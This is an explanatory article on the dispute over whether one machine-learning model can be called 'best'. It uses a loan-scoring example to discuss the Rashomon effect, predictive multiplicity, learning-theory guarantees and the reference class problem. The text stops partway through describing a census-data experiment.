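# Is there a single best machine-learning model? The dispute over model selection, ambiguity and values

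## How a model comes to be called the best

Machine learning is the practice of having a computer derive a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. A bank, for example, might use records of past borrowers to derive a rule that sorts new applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. Such a rule is called a classifier. Developers usually train dozens or hundreds of candidates, score them all on the same records, keep the one with the top score and call it "the best model". Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have long argued over whether it deserves the name. Critics hold that the data and the stated goal often leave several models acceptable, and that values help decide among them. Defenders answer that measured performance is a sound basis for choosing, and that more data would settle much of what looks undecided.

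A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes training data and returns a model, which is a trained rule that maps inputs to predictions. The model class is the set of models the algorithm can choose from, for example all linear formulas in an applicant's income and debts, or all decision trees with at most ten branches.

### From loan records to a winner

Before training a model, the bank has to define the population, the people to whom the rule will apply, which here means next year's applicants. Its records cover only past applicants who received a loan, since nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank also has to choose the inputs (income, debts, payment history) and the label, which is the outcome to predict. "Default" might mean 90 days without payment within two years of the loan, or 60 days within one, and the two definitions count different people as defaulters.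 Bruce Hoadley, a researcher at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, described a simplified version of a real system in a comment printed with Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Its 24 inputs were a credit-card customer's monthly bills and payments over the past year, and its label was whether the customer avoided severe delinquency over the next six months.

The loss is the numerical penalty for a wrong or inaccurate prediction. The simplest loss assigns 1 to an error and 0 to a correct answer, so the average loss is the share of applicants the model gets wrong. But a bank may lose far more on a default than on turning away a good customer, and may prefer a penalty of 4 for a missed default and 1 for a needless refusal. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant with given inputs defaults. Predicting repayment then has an average loss of 4*p* and predicting default has an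 average loss of 1 − *p*, so predicting default is better once *p* exceeds 0.2. Under equal penalties the cut-off is 0.5. An applicant with a 30 per cent chance of default therefore gets the loan under equal penalties and is refused under the bank's, even though the facts are not in dispute. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University make the general point that different loss functions lead to different optimal prediction rules.

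The bank cares about its losses on future applicants, and its files hold only past ones. Theory bridges the gap by supposing a data-generating distribution, a fixed probability distribution over inputs *X* and labels *Y* from which every record, old or new, is an independent draw. The risk of a model *f* is its expected loss over that distribution:

*R*(*f*) = E[*L*(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

The Bayes-optimal predictor is the predictor with the lowest possible risk, but it can still be wrong. If 30 per cent of applicants with identical inputs default, and both kinds of error carry the same penalty, the Bayes-optimal prediction is that all of them will repay, which is wrong for 30 in every 100. The predictor is also optimal only for a particular distribution, set of inputs and loss. Adding length of employment to the inputs, for example, may make a different predictor optimal.

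The assumption of a single fixed distribution is strong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prediction problem treats the sample and the people the predictions are later applied to as one population, whereas a system in use acts as a policy intervention. A bank that starts refusing certain applicants changes who borrows, and perhaps who applies. Even when the distribution stays fixed, developers have only finite samples of it. The distribution itself "remains out of our reach", according to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of research on equally good models.

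So they estimate risk. Suppose the bank has 10,000 past loans. It gives 8,000 to the learning algorithms as training data, sets 1,000 aside as validation data for comparing the candidates, and locks away the last 1,000 as test data for a final check. The separation matters because a flexible model can fit its training records perfectly, accidents included, and still predict new cases badly. Developers often split at random. For a project in the 1970s to forecast ozone in Los Angeles, Breiman instead trained on the first five years of measurements and tested on the last two, which is closer to what a forecaster faces. (The project failed, with too many false alarms.)

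Developers make many decisions in producing the candidate models. Ganesh and colleagues describe three kinds, though most real decisions mix all three. A decision is intentional if the developer understands its effect and wants it, as with a penalty added to make the model fairer. It is conventional if the developer follows habit, as with a neural network chosen because neural networks are popular. It is arbitrary if nobody can tell beforehand what it will do. The standard example is the random seed, a number that fixes the random elements of training.

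The team picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on the validation data, runs it once on the test data and reports that score. The test is needed because the winning validation score is too optimistic, since the best of 200 noisy results probably benefited from luck. The test score becomes unreliable for the same reason if developers consult the test data while they are still adjusting their models. Hoadley admitted that in both industry and academia "there is sometimes a little tinkering, which involves peeking at the test sample".

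Researchers hold the same contest in public and call it a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its parts as a learning problem, a dataset split into a training and an evaluation set, a metric, and a leaderboard that ranks the models. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) describe how entrants on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions, check their progress repeatedly against one held-out set, while a separate test set, used only once, determines the final ranking. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the whole method as a trick in which researchers may do anything with the training set and then rank the models on the test set. There are both theorems and a long track record on the separate question of what such a ranking guarantees.

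### Two models with the same score

Suppose two of the bank's candidate models, A and B, tie for the highest accuracy. Each misclassifies 200 of the 1,000 validation applicants, so each is 80 per cent accurate. Both models misclassify 120 of the applicants.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 720 | 80 |
| **A wrong** | 80 | 120 |

Each model misclassifies 80 people whom the other classifies correctly. Since only two predictions are possible, A and B disagree about exactly those 160. With the same tied scores, they would have agreed about everyone if they had made the same 200 errors, and disagreed about 400 people if they had shared none. The bank's choice of model decides the loan for the 160 applicants and makes no difference to the other 840. The bank can't use accuracy to choose, because each model is correct for 80 of the 160.

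Exact ties are rare, but a narrow win is only slightly better evidence that one model is superior. With 160 disagreements, the standard error of the difference between the two accuracies is √160/1,000, or about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead could easily disappear on another thousand applicants. A contributor who signs as Jessica, writing on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, objects to calling whatever came out ahead on one sample "optimal," because repeating the same data collection would give a different "optimal" value.

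Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the data do not settle which model to accept. Ambiguity, a slightly wider term, means that the data and the stated goal together leave more than one model acceptable. If the bank's only goal is accuracy, A and B are an example of ambiguity.

### Three meanings of "unbiased"

The bank may also want to advertise its winner as unbiased, and here one word covers three demands.

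To a statistician, an estimate is biased if its expected value over repeated samples differs from the true value. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, contrasts this systematic distortion with random error, which "balances out on the average". A learning algorithm is biased if its default probabilities come out five points too high, sample after sample. If they are too high on one sample and too low on the next, the problem is variance. Statisticians do not always want zero bias. Expected squared error is the sum of squared bias, variance and a noise term that no model can remove, and accepting a little bias often reduces variance by more than it adds in squared bias. Bradley Efron of Stanford, in another of the comments on Breiman, labelled the twentieth century "100 years of unbiasedness". He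 argued that the newer algorithms, some with more adjustable parameters than data points, must owe their success to some form of biased estimation.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that let a learning algorithm go beyond its data, or in the words of *Why we need biased AI* (2022), "constraints of the algorithm's hypothesis space". The term implies no criticism. If an applicant's combination of income, debts and payment history occurs nowhere in the 8,000 training records, one rule that fits every record may approve her while another that fits them equally well refuses her. The algorithm can choose between them only by making an assumption, such as that similar applicants behave alike. Without inductive bias, it could not make predictions about anyone new. An appendix to *How to Shift Bias* shows that, for a simple learner, the strongest possible inductive bias minimises statistical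 bias if the assumption is correct and maximises it if the assumption is wrong.

The third demand is that a system not treat people unfairly. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, uses Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's definition, which says that a system discriminates unfairly if it denies people a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". One of Stinson's cases involves no estimation, so it has no statistical error to correct. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, and then were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The harm came from using alphabetical order to hand out something scarce.

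A model can meet one of these demands and fail another. Even if default probabilities are right on average in every neighbourhood, the bank may refuse one neighbourhood three times as often as the next because incomes there are lower, and nobody can judge from the error rates whether that is fair. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, conclude from a survey of the literature that bias in the steps leading to a model may worsen the bias of the finished model, lessen it or leave it unchanged. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, sensibly recommend that whoever calls a system biased should name the standard it violates and say whether the violation is bad. A and B could be equally accurate but differ in bias if the 80 errors that only A makes fell mostly on one group.

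### Breiman and the Rashomon effect

The worry about equally good models predates the present machine-learning boom, and Breiman named it. He trained as a probabilist and spent thirteen years as a consultant before joining the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980. In 2001 he published a paper attacking his own profession. He wrote that statisticians fall into two cultures. Data modellers assume that a stochastic model, such as a linear regression with random noise, generated the data. They estimate its parameters and check how well it fits. Algorithmic modellers treat the mechanism as unknown and judge a model by how accurately it predicts. Breiman estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians were data modellers and 2 per cent were algorithmic modellers.

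He complained that data modellers draw conclusions about nature from facts that are only about their model. The usual checks on fit are too weak to prevent this. When he simulated a regression problem in seven dimensions and made it more and more nonlinear, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Two statisticians can therefore fit different models to the same data, find that both models pass every check, and reach different conclusions about what causes what.

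Breiman named the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which witnesses to one crime give very different accounts of it in court. The effect occurs when a class of functions contains many different descriptions with about the same minimum error rate. His plainest example is a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 such subsets, and generally many come within 1 per cent of the lowest error. He gave three equations to show what such near-ties could look like, and the first two share no variables. He also found the effect in his own culture's tools. Removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could give him a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions, again with about equal test error.

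Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that data modellers therefore could not determine which model generated the data. Breiman still used test-set accuracy as his criterion, and his partial remedy was to combine many competing models, as a random forest does by letting many trees vote. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, doubts that this is enough, because averaging can stabilize predictions without ensuring that the model uses the right information. D'Amour adds that the Rashomon effect matters even when a model is used only to automate a decision, as in credit scoring, and not to learn about nature.

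Hoadley was building a scorecard at Fair, Isaac when he found that every model with between 27 and 36 customer characteristics performed the same on the test sample. He kept the one with 27 because he wanted the model to be as small as possible. David Cox, the most hostile of the commentators, did not use fit as his primary basis for choosing a model. He wanted a link with background knowledge and some indication of the process behind the data. He also noted that people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in which the data arose.

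Later writers formalized this idea as the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a given class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best one found. The tolerance in the regression example was 1 per cent. Predictive multiplicity means that models in the set give different predictions for the same individual, as A and B do for 160 applicants. Its extent varies greatly from case to case.

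### Where the positions part

People disagree first about whether there is a best predictor for A and B to approximate. If a data-generating distribution really exists, some predictor has the lowest risk, and one of the two models may be closer to it than the other. This comparison has no meaning if the distribution is only a theoretical device. People who accept that a best predictor exists still disagree about whether data and method can single out one model. Another 10,000 loans or one more input might separate A from B, or several models might fit all the evidence a bank could realistically collect.

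If A and B remain tied, the bank has to choose between them in some other way. It could toss a coin, favour small models such as Hoadley's, or judge which applicants should bear the errors. Only the last is openly a moral choice, and philosophers dispute whether the other two are morally neutral. If the bank then said, "Our best model is right about 80 per cent of the time," the statement would describe A and B equally well. An applicant who read it would not learn that another model with the same score might have approved her. One side of the dispute considers "best model" harmless shorthand, while the other thinks it obscures a choice that somebody made and ought to defend.

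## The case for choosing one model by measured performance

Defenders of the usual practice call a model "best" if it has the lowest risk for a stated task, loss and model class, and they accept that changing any of these may change the winner. In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, Hogg and Villar (2024) write that the field considers a trained model good if it performs well on held-out data. Its internal workings hardly matter. A practitioner can replace a 23-layer network with a 42-layer one without any analysis, and nobody minds if very different internal weights predict equally well. Hogg and Villar find this standard inadequate for much of physics. The discovery that the universe is expanding would have impressed nobody, they point out, if Hubble and Humason had merely announced a network that predicted the redshifts of new galaxies. The standard is better suited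 to a bank that sorts loan applicants, because the bank is not trying to discover why people default.

The defence also needs a reason to believe that the model with the lowest measured loss has close to the lowest risk, and statistical learning theory provides one.

### From a low score to a low risk

Empirical risk minimisation is the rule of choosing the model in a class with the lowest average loss on the data. Many learning algorithms try to follow it on the training data, and a team follows it again when it compares finished candidates on the validation data. This second step is easier to analyse because the candidates exist before anyone looks at the validation data. Suppose a bank has 1,000 candidates and 10,000 validation cases, and counts every error as a loss of 1.

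The measured loss of any single candidate is an average over 10,000 independent cases, so it is probably close to that candidate's risk. A result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the odds: the chance that an average over *m* cases misses the true value by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*m*ε²). With 1,000 candidates there are 1,000 opportunities for a misleading score, so the chance that at least one score misses by more than ε is at most 1,000 times as large. Write |*H*| for the number of models in the class and δ for the chance of failure the bank will tolerate. Setting 2|*H*|e^(−2*m*ε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives

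ε = √( ln(2|*H*|/δ) / (2*m*) )

For 1,000 models, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.023. So there is at least a 95 per cent probability that all 1,000 scores lie within about 2.3 percentage points of the risks they estimate.

Suppose the best candidate has a risk of 0.180. Its measured loss is at most 0.023 higher, or 0.203. The winner's measured loss is no higher than that, because the winner has the lowest measured loss of all the candidates. Its risk can exceed its measured loss by at most 0.023, so its risk is at most 0.226, which is 0.046, or 2ε, above the best candidate's risk. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, sets out the same inequalities for classes in general.

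Theorists call this a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, where δ corresponds to "probably" and ε to "approximately". A class is learnable in this sense if, for any δ and ε, some sample size is large enough to meet them for every data-generating distribution. The gap depends only weakly on the number of models, but halving it takes four times as many cases. With a million candidates instead of 1,000, it grows from 0.046 to 0.059.

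The guarantee is weaker for a smaller bank. With 200 candidates and 1,000 validation cases, the guaranteed gap is about 0.13, so the winner could in principle be wrong about an extra 13 applicants in every 100. The guarantee is this loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution, including bizarre ones. Sterkenburg (2023), in an earlier paper also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, notes that experiments in the early 1990s already showed much smaller samples to be enough in practice. The 95 per cent also describes the procedure before the data come in, and does not mean that the particular model the bank chose has a 95 per cent chance of being nearly the best. To infer anything about that model from the reliability of the procedure, the bank needs a further argument, for example that anyone who follows the procedure for a whole career will go wrong in only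 a small share of cases.

### What 10,000 test cases can tell apart

In practice, people defend a trained model by pointing to its score on a separate test set, as Sterkenburg observes, and seldom cite these theorems. The mathematics is simpler here because the test involves a single model, chosen without regard to its results on those cases. If a model gets 80 per cent of 10,000 test cases right, the standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2/10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a range of 79.2 to 80.8 per cent, which is precise enough for most business decisions.

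Comparing two models is harder, and how hard depends on how often they disagree. The bank's models A and B disagreed about 16 per cent of applicants, which would be 1,600 people in a test set of 10,000. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is then about √1,600/10,000, again 0.4 points. The test would easily separate an 80 per cent model from a 78 per cent one, but a lead of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. If the models disagreed about only 200 people, the standard error would fall to 0.14 points, and the same lead would be just over two standard errors. For models that differ as much as A and B, a bank would need about 640,000 test cases before a true gap of 0.1 points equalled two standard errors, and few banks have that many comparable loans.

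### Low risk without a unique model

So the guarantee covers the risk of whatever model the procedure returns, without singling out a model. Empirical risk minimisation does not specify how to break ties, and Sterkenburg can leave this open because the proof works however the developer breaks them. Only one of the 1,000 candidates might have a risk within 0.046 of the best, or 900 of them might.

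Models in the band may still disagree about individuals. When two classifiers with two possible answers disagree about someone, one of them must be wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. If each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they disagree on at most 2 per cent of cases, and the choice between them affects few people. If each is wrong 20 per cent of the time, they can disagree on up to 40 per cent. Nearly equal risks therefore do not ensure agreement unless the risks are also low. Loan default is hard to predict, so the models in the lending example have much more room to disagree.

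Defenders cannot promise more, but Lin (2025), in *A Plea for History and Philosophy of Statistics and Machine Learning*, argues for a principle that would excuse them. This principle, achievabilism, holds that the standard for judging a method of inference should depend on what is achievable in the problem at hand. Lin's main example is the work of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In 1933 they proposed a demanding standard for hypothesis tests, under which a test must be at least as good as every rival at detecting a false hypothesis, whatever the truth is. Tests can meet this standard when the question is whether a coin favours heads, but no test can when the question is whether the coin is unfair in either direction. In 1936 Neyman and Pearson therefore accepted a lower standard for problems of the second type and kept the higher one wherever it was attainable.

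A defender can argue by the same reasoning that near-lowest risk is a sensible standard when no feasible amount of data would identify a single best model. But the same principle implies that if the bank could get data on another 5,000 loans, and that data would show whether A or B performs better, stopping at a tie falls short of a standard the bank could meet.

### A justification relative to the model class

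Sceptics also make a more general objection based on the no-free-lunch theorems, which show, roughly, that any fixed procedure for turning data into a model fails in some possible situation where another succeeds. Some have concluded that the standard methods are no more justified than their opposites. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, answer that the theorems concern procedures whose only input is data, while standard methods such as empirical risk minimisation also take a model class, which contains the assumptions about the problem. A bank can use the same rule with linear formulas or with decision trees. One can reasonably expect such a rule only to do well relative to the class it is given, and the guarantee shows that it does.

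Sterkenburg and Grünwald test the claim by reversing the rule. "Anti-ERM" picks the model with the most errors on the data, and the same mathematics, reversed, shows that it ends up close to the worst model in the class. Treating the two rules as equally justified therefore means treating a method that leads to the best predictions available from one's class as no better founded than one that leads to the worst, which they reasonably call "an aberration".

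The same argument applies to comparing learning algorithms. Suppose an analyst splits *n* records in half, trains *k* algorithms on one half, and keeps the model that makes the fewest errors on the other half. On average, the risk of the chosen model exceeds that of the best of the *k* algorithms by no more than √(ln *k*/*n*), which is about 0.023 with 200 algorithms and 10,000 records. This bound holds whether the candidates are neural networks, decision trees or a mixture.

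The reply draws on a point about induction made by the philosopher Elliott Sober. David Hume supposed that all reasoning from past to future rests on one assumption, that nature is uniform, which nobody can prove without circularity. Sober replied that every such inference needs some assumption, but different inferences can rest on different ones. The bank has to assume only that some formula based on income, debts and payment history predicts default tolerably well, not that past data is a good guide in general.

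That belief still needs support, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. If every model in the class is poor, the rule will select a poor model that is nearly the best in the class. The bank's defence of its class will rest on earlier experience, which rests on further assumptions, and this leads back to the ordinary problem of induction. The guarantee also requires that old and new cases be independent draws from one distribution, and some critics doubt that such a distribution exists. The reply does establish that some methods are better than others once someone has chosen a class, so "best" is still meaningful if it means "best in this class".

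### The argument for simple classes

The risk of a chosen model is the sum of the risk of the best model in its class and the chosen model's excess risk over that best model. A richer class usually lowers the first part and raises the second, because a model flexible enough to fit almost any data will also fit chance patterns.

The usual measure of a model class's richness is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. Counting the models doesn't work, because even a linear formula has infinitely many possible weights. In a plot of applicants by income and debts, for example, each model might be a straight line with approvals on one side. Lines can separate three suitably placed applicants in all eight possible ways, but no four applicants in all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension can differ from the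 number of adjustable parameters. It is infinite for sine waves with a single adjustable frequency, because they can fit any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points.

The central theorem of the field is that a class is learnable, in the probably-approximately-correct sense, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The error term grows with the square root of that dimension. Sterkenburg uses these results to make a means-ends argument that anyone who wants a guarantee of learnability must use a simple class, and that a simpler class gives a stronger guarantee. The argument recommends a strategy and doesn't assume that the world is simple. As the statistician Peter Grünwald has put it, a strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false.

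The advice becomes absurd if taken to its limit, since the simplest class contains one model and leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg therefore turns to structural risk minimisation, which orders classes from simple to complex and adds a penalty to each model's measured loss according to its class. (AIC and BIC, two other criteria for choosing models, also penalise complexity.) Favouring simplicity in this way can improve the developer's error bound a lot and worsen it only slightly. With 100 nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100, the bound is roughly half that of an unpenalised search of the whole collection if the best model is in the 25th class, and only about 2 per cent worse if it is in the 100th.

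The argument's weak point is its reliance on an ordering of the classes. Any ordering provides a guarantee of this type if the developer fixes it before seeing the data, and Sterkenburg concedes that theory gives no way to identify the right one. Hoadley's preference for the 27-characteristic scorecard over equally accurate larger ones fits the argument if he ranked scorecards by size in advance. Someone who had ranked them differently could use the same argument for a different scorecard.

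### Why very large networks are a problem for the theory

Modern neural networks do very well despite going against the advice about simple classes. They are flexible enough to fit training data with randomly assigned labels, so bounds based on the richness of the whole class guarantee almost nothing. Yet they often predict new cases accurately, even without an explicit penalty for complexity. As networks grow, their error on new cases can rise around the size at which they first fit the training data perfectly and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Sterkenburg leaves open what remains of the classical argument in such cases.

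One family of explanations is that the usual methods of adjusting weights step by step tend to reach networks that not only fit the data but also have small weights or wide margins between the categories, which amounts to an implicit preference for simplicity. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) covers this idea and two others: an analysis of training in infinitely wide networks, and the hypothesis that a large network succeeds because it contains a favourable smaller one that training can find.

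To test whether the training process needs to be sophisticated, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a hypothetical learner that picks its weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the *n* training examples. If a small network of width *w* and depth *d* could explain the data, a large network of width *W* and depth *D* with weights picked this way has an error rate of at most about *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling the large network's width doubles this bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights. The bound holds because the small network can be embedded in the large one in so many ways that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than bad ones that also fit.

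This result helps the defenders because two random picks that each match the truth on all but 1 per cent of cases can differ noticeably from each other on at most 2 per cent, however different their weights. But nobody can run such a learner on a real network, and the bound weakens quickly when labels are noisy. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound grows with that share multiplied by the network's width, so for a network 1,000 units wide it is useless at one wrong label in 1,000. Loan records are far noisier than that, since people with identical inputs often have different outcomes.

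Defenders can still rely on the test set. The calculation that gave 79.2 to 80.8 per cent uses only the number of correct answers, so it works for a network with a billion weights as well as for a scorecard with 27 characteristics. One can measure whether a network generalises without knowing why, at least on cases like those in the test.

### Are near-ties harmless?

The remaining argument is practical, and it may be the one that persuades most people who deploy models. Suppose the bank keeps every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the lowest measured, then picks one carelessly. On the records at hand, that model makes at most 100 more errors per 10,000 applicants than the best one. The gap could be somewhat larger on new applicants because of sampling error, which more validation data will reduce. If the models tie exactly, the expected number of additional errors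 is zero, apart from sampling error. The bank also has to act in the meantime. Collecting 640,000 test cases to settle a difference of a tenth of a percentage point could take years, and suspending all lending until then would hurt every creditworthy applicant, including those whom all the models would approve.

This argument is sound for averages but has limits when applied to individuals. Models A and B tie on accuracy, yet the choice between them decides the loan outcome for 160 of the 1,000 validation applicants. The tolerance caps the difference in average loss, but it puts no useful limit on how many people get a different decision.

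A defender can answer that whichever model the bank picks will misjudge some applicants, and that an applicant who knows nothing about the models faces the same 20 per cent chance of a mistake from either. On this view, she can't complain afterwards about the choice because she had no reason to prefer the other model beforehand. This answer is fair when the models' disagreements are scattered more or less at random, but weaker when they follow a pattern. A self-employed applicant may know that A relies heavily on payslips and misjudges people like her, in which case her own chance of a mistake under A is well above 20 per cent. The answer is weaker still if every bank in town uses A, because each will then make the same mistake about her.

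The average also depends on whose losses it counts. Suppose the bank uses its own penalties, 4 for a missed default and 1 for a needless refusal, to compare two further models on 1,000 applicants. Model C misses 30 defaults and needlessly refuses 80 people, while Model D misses 10 defaults and needlessly refuses 160. Both have a total penalty of 200, so the bank is indifferent between them. But D turns away twice as many people who would have repaid, so the tie is not harmless to applicants, even on average across the whole group.

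Measurement can still settle this case. If the bank raises the penalty for a needless refusal from 1 to 2 to account for what the applicant loses, C scores 280 and D scores 360, so C is the better model. But the bank could not have worked out from loan records, however many it had, that the penalty should be 2.

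## The view that there is no true distribution to approximate

The guarantees that support choosing a model by its measured performance assume that past and future applicants are independent draws from one probability distribution. Many researchers go further and treat that distribution as what a model should reproduce. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write in their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) that ideally "we would like to match the true data-generating distribution". Someone who knew it would have a predictor for every purpose. For example, if two banks knew each applicant's true probability of default, one could refuse everyone above 20 per cent and the other everyone above 50 per cent.

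Höltgen and Williamson (2026), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, deny that a true distribution exists where the data describe people. They accept that human behaviour shows patterns and that models learn them, but deny that a fixed set of probabilities generates those patterns. If they are right, there is no Bayes-optimal predictor for lending, and a bank cannot define the "best model" as the one closest to it.

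### From dice to borrowers

Belief in true probabilities comes most naturally in gambling. A fair die seems to have a one-in-six chance of landing on each face, whoever throws it. Höltgen and Williamson prefer the philosopher Michael Strevens's explanation that such probabilities have "a certain kind of stability under the impact of additional information". The odds look like physical facts because knowing more about the table or the croupier rarely helps a gambler, though occasionally it does. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette well enough for them to use it in casinos, where they worked with different odds from the other players at the table.

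In their view, quantum mechanics does not save the idea of a true distribution. Some versions of it are deterministic. Even if the world is not deterministic, tiny differences in conditions might give the same coin a chance of heads above one half on one throw and below one half on the next. Nobody could compute those chances, so they can hardly be what a bank estimates from loan records.

One could identify the true distribution with frequencies in a real population. The true chance of default for a given profile would then be the share of people with that profile who default. But the bank still has to choose the population, which could be next year's applicants or those of the next ten years, in one region or the whole country. The choice may hardly matter for common profiles. With many inputs, though, most profiles are rare, and a rare profile's default rate over ten years can differ a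 lot from its rate over twenty.

Höltgen and Williamson imagine borrowers with a very high income and otherwise favourable attributes. Only three among millions of records fit this description, and two of them happened to default. On the frequency reading, the true chance of default is two thirds, so the bank should refuse anyone like them. One more such borrower would lower the figure to a half by repaying or raise it to three quarters by defaulting. A sensible lender wants a model to capture the general pattern that people with higher incomes default less, not to reproduce this number.

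They add that the population has to include past and future borrowers if the bank is to learn about one from the other, so some of the three may already be in the files. In practice, the cases a bank has learned from do not overlap with the cases it has to predict, but the standard framework treats the data as draws with replacement, as if the same cases could turn up again.

A defender can appeal to an abstract distribution instead of actual frequencies, and treat the whole population as only a sample from it. Two defaults among three people are then bad luck, and the true chance for that profile might be 3 per cent. This is a better reply, but nobody can observe the 3 per cent, and we need independent support for the claim that it exists. Höltgen and Williamson quote the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, who says "you need a lot of good arguments" to suppose there is such a measure.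 On Cartwright's account, physicists have looked for quantities that stand in stable relations to one another, while people who study society mostly work with quantities that interest them directly or are easy to measure, which need not be stable.

### One applicant, three risks

The choice of inputs causes a related difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose a loan applicant is 28 years old and self-employed. In the bank's records, 18 per cent of borrowers under 30 defaulted, as did 30 per cent of the self-employed. Only 40 borrowers were both, and 4 of them (10 per cent) defaulted. If the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 20 per cent, it will refuse the applicant if it uses the rate for the self-employed, but approve the loan if it uses either of the other two. All three rates are correct, and nothing in the records makes any one of them the applicant's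 own risk.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, explains why this advice does not settle which class to use. Narrow classes hold few cases, so two more defaults among the 40 would raise the rate from 10 to 15 per cent. Some classes also cannot be ranked by narrowness. Men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither is narrower than the other. The narrowest possible class contains only the person in question.

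An American court once relied on a class of that kind. In 1991 officers at John F. Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin, and the evidence showed that he had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total he had smuggled, which the court first estimated by multiplying the known amount by eight. That judgment was set aside for lack of "specific evidence". Analysts then turned to 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport, and legal scholars asked why Shonubi should be grouped with them rather than with all smugglers at the airport, or with all Nigerian smugglers at any airport. He also belonged to the class of toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, where he worked.

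As Buchholz notes, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects all the common interpretations of probability, not just the definition of probability as a frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies Hájek's point to judgments about individual cases. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief rather than a physical tendency still has to decide which facts should shape that belief.

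Machine learning makes the problem less visible because a model usually draws on people with similar inputs as well as those with identical ones, and the developer's choice of inputs determines who counts as similar. Höltgen and Williamson argue that people "are not samples from distributions." They complain that researchers usually take the inputs as given and then speak of the probability for a profile as though it belonged to the person.

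Buchholz is more hopeful about the technology, arguing that some deep neural networks can overcome particular instances of the problem. Records with very many attributes allow narrow descriptions, large numbers of records make those descriptions more reliable, and these networks can often use both without losing accuracy on new cases. The argument seems right for prediction, because how narrow a description can be before it becomes unreliable depends on the method and the data. But the networks do not give the applicant a single risk, because two equally accurate ones with the same inputs may assign her different risks. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, likewise hold that making many predictions at once mitigates the problem without solving it for an individual. Höltgen and Williamson object that this approach presupposes repeated draws from a distribution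 with the inputs already fixed.

Höltgen (2026) concludes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a way of describing a case and a rule that turns the description into a number. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer, a figure presumably based on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks she could rightly call it her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on the method.

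According to Höltgen, calibration makes such numbers useful, meaning that the predictions for a set of cases add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants default. A model that gives everyone a 20 per cent risk is calibrated on the whole group. A second model gives 500 applicants a 10 per cent risk and the other 500 a 30 per cent risk, and 50 of the first group and 150 of the second default. This model is also calibrated, and it is more useful because the bank can tell the two groups apart. An applicant in the second group has a 20 per cent risk under the first model and a 30 per cent risk under the second, although both models' predictions add up to the 200 defaults that occur.

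### One year of census data or four

Höltgen and Williamson also ran an experiment on how much the choice of population affects predictions. They used data from the four largest states in ACS Income, a dataset for predicting people's income from US census records. Their models were logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They used boosting in a coarse version with 100 trees of at most three levels, a tuned version with 400 trees of at most eight, and a fine version with 500 trees of at most ten.

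They trained the models in pairs. In each pair, they trained one model on half of the 2017 records and the other on those same records plus half of the records from each year from 2014 to 2016. They then used both models to make predictions for people in the 2018 data.

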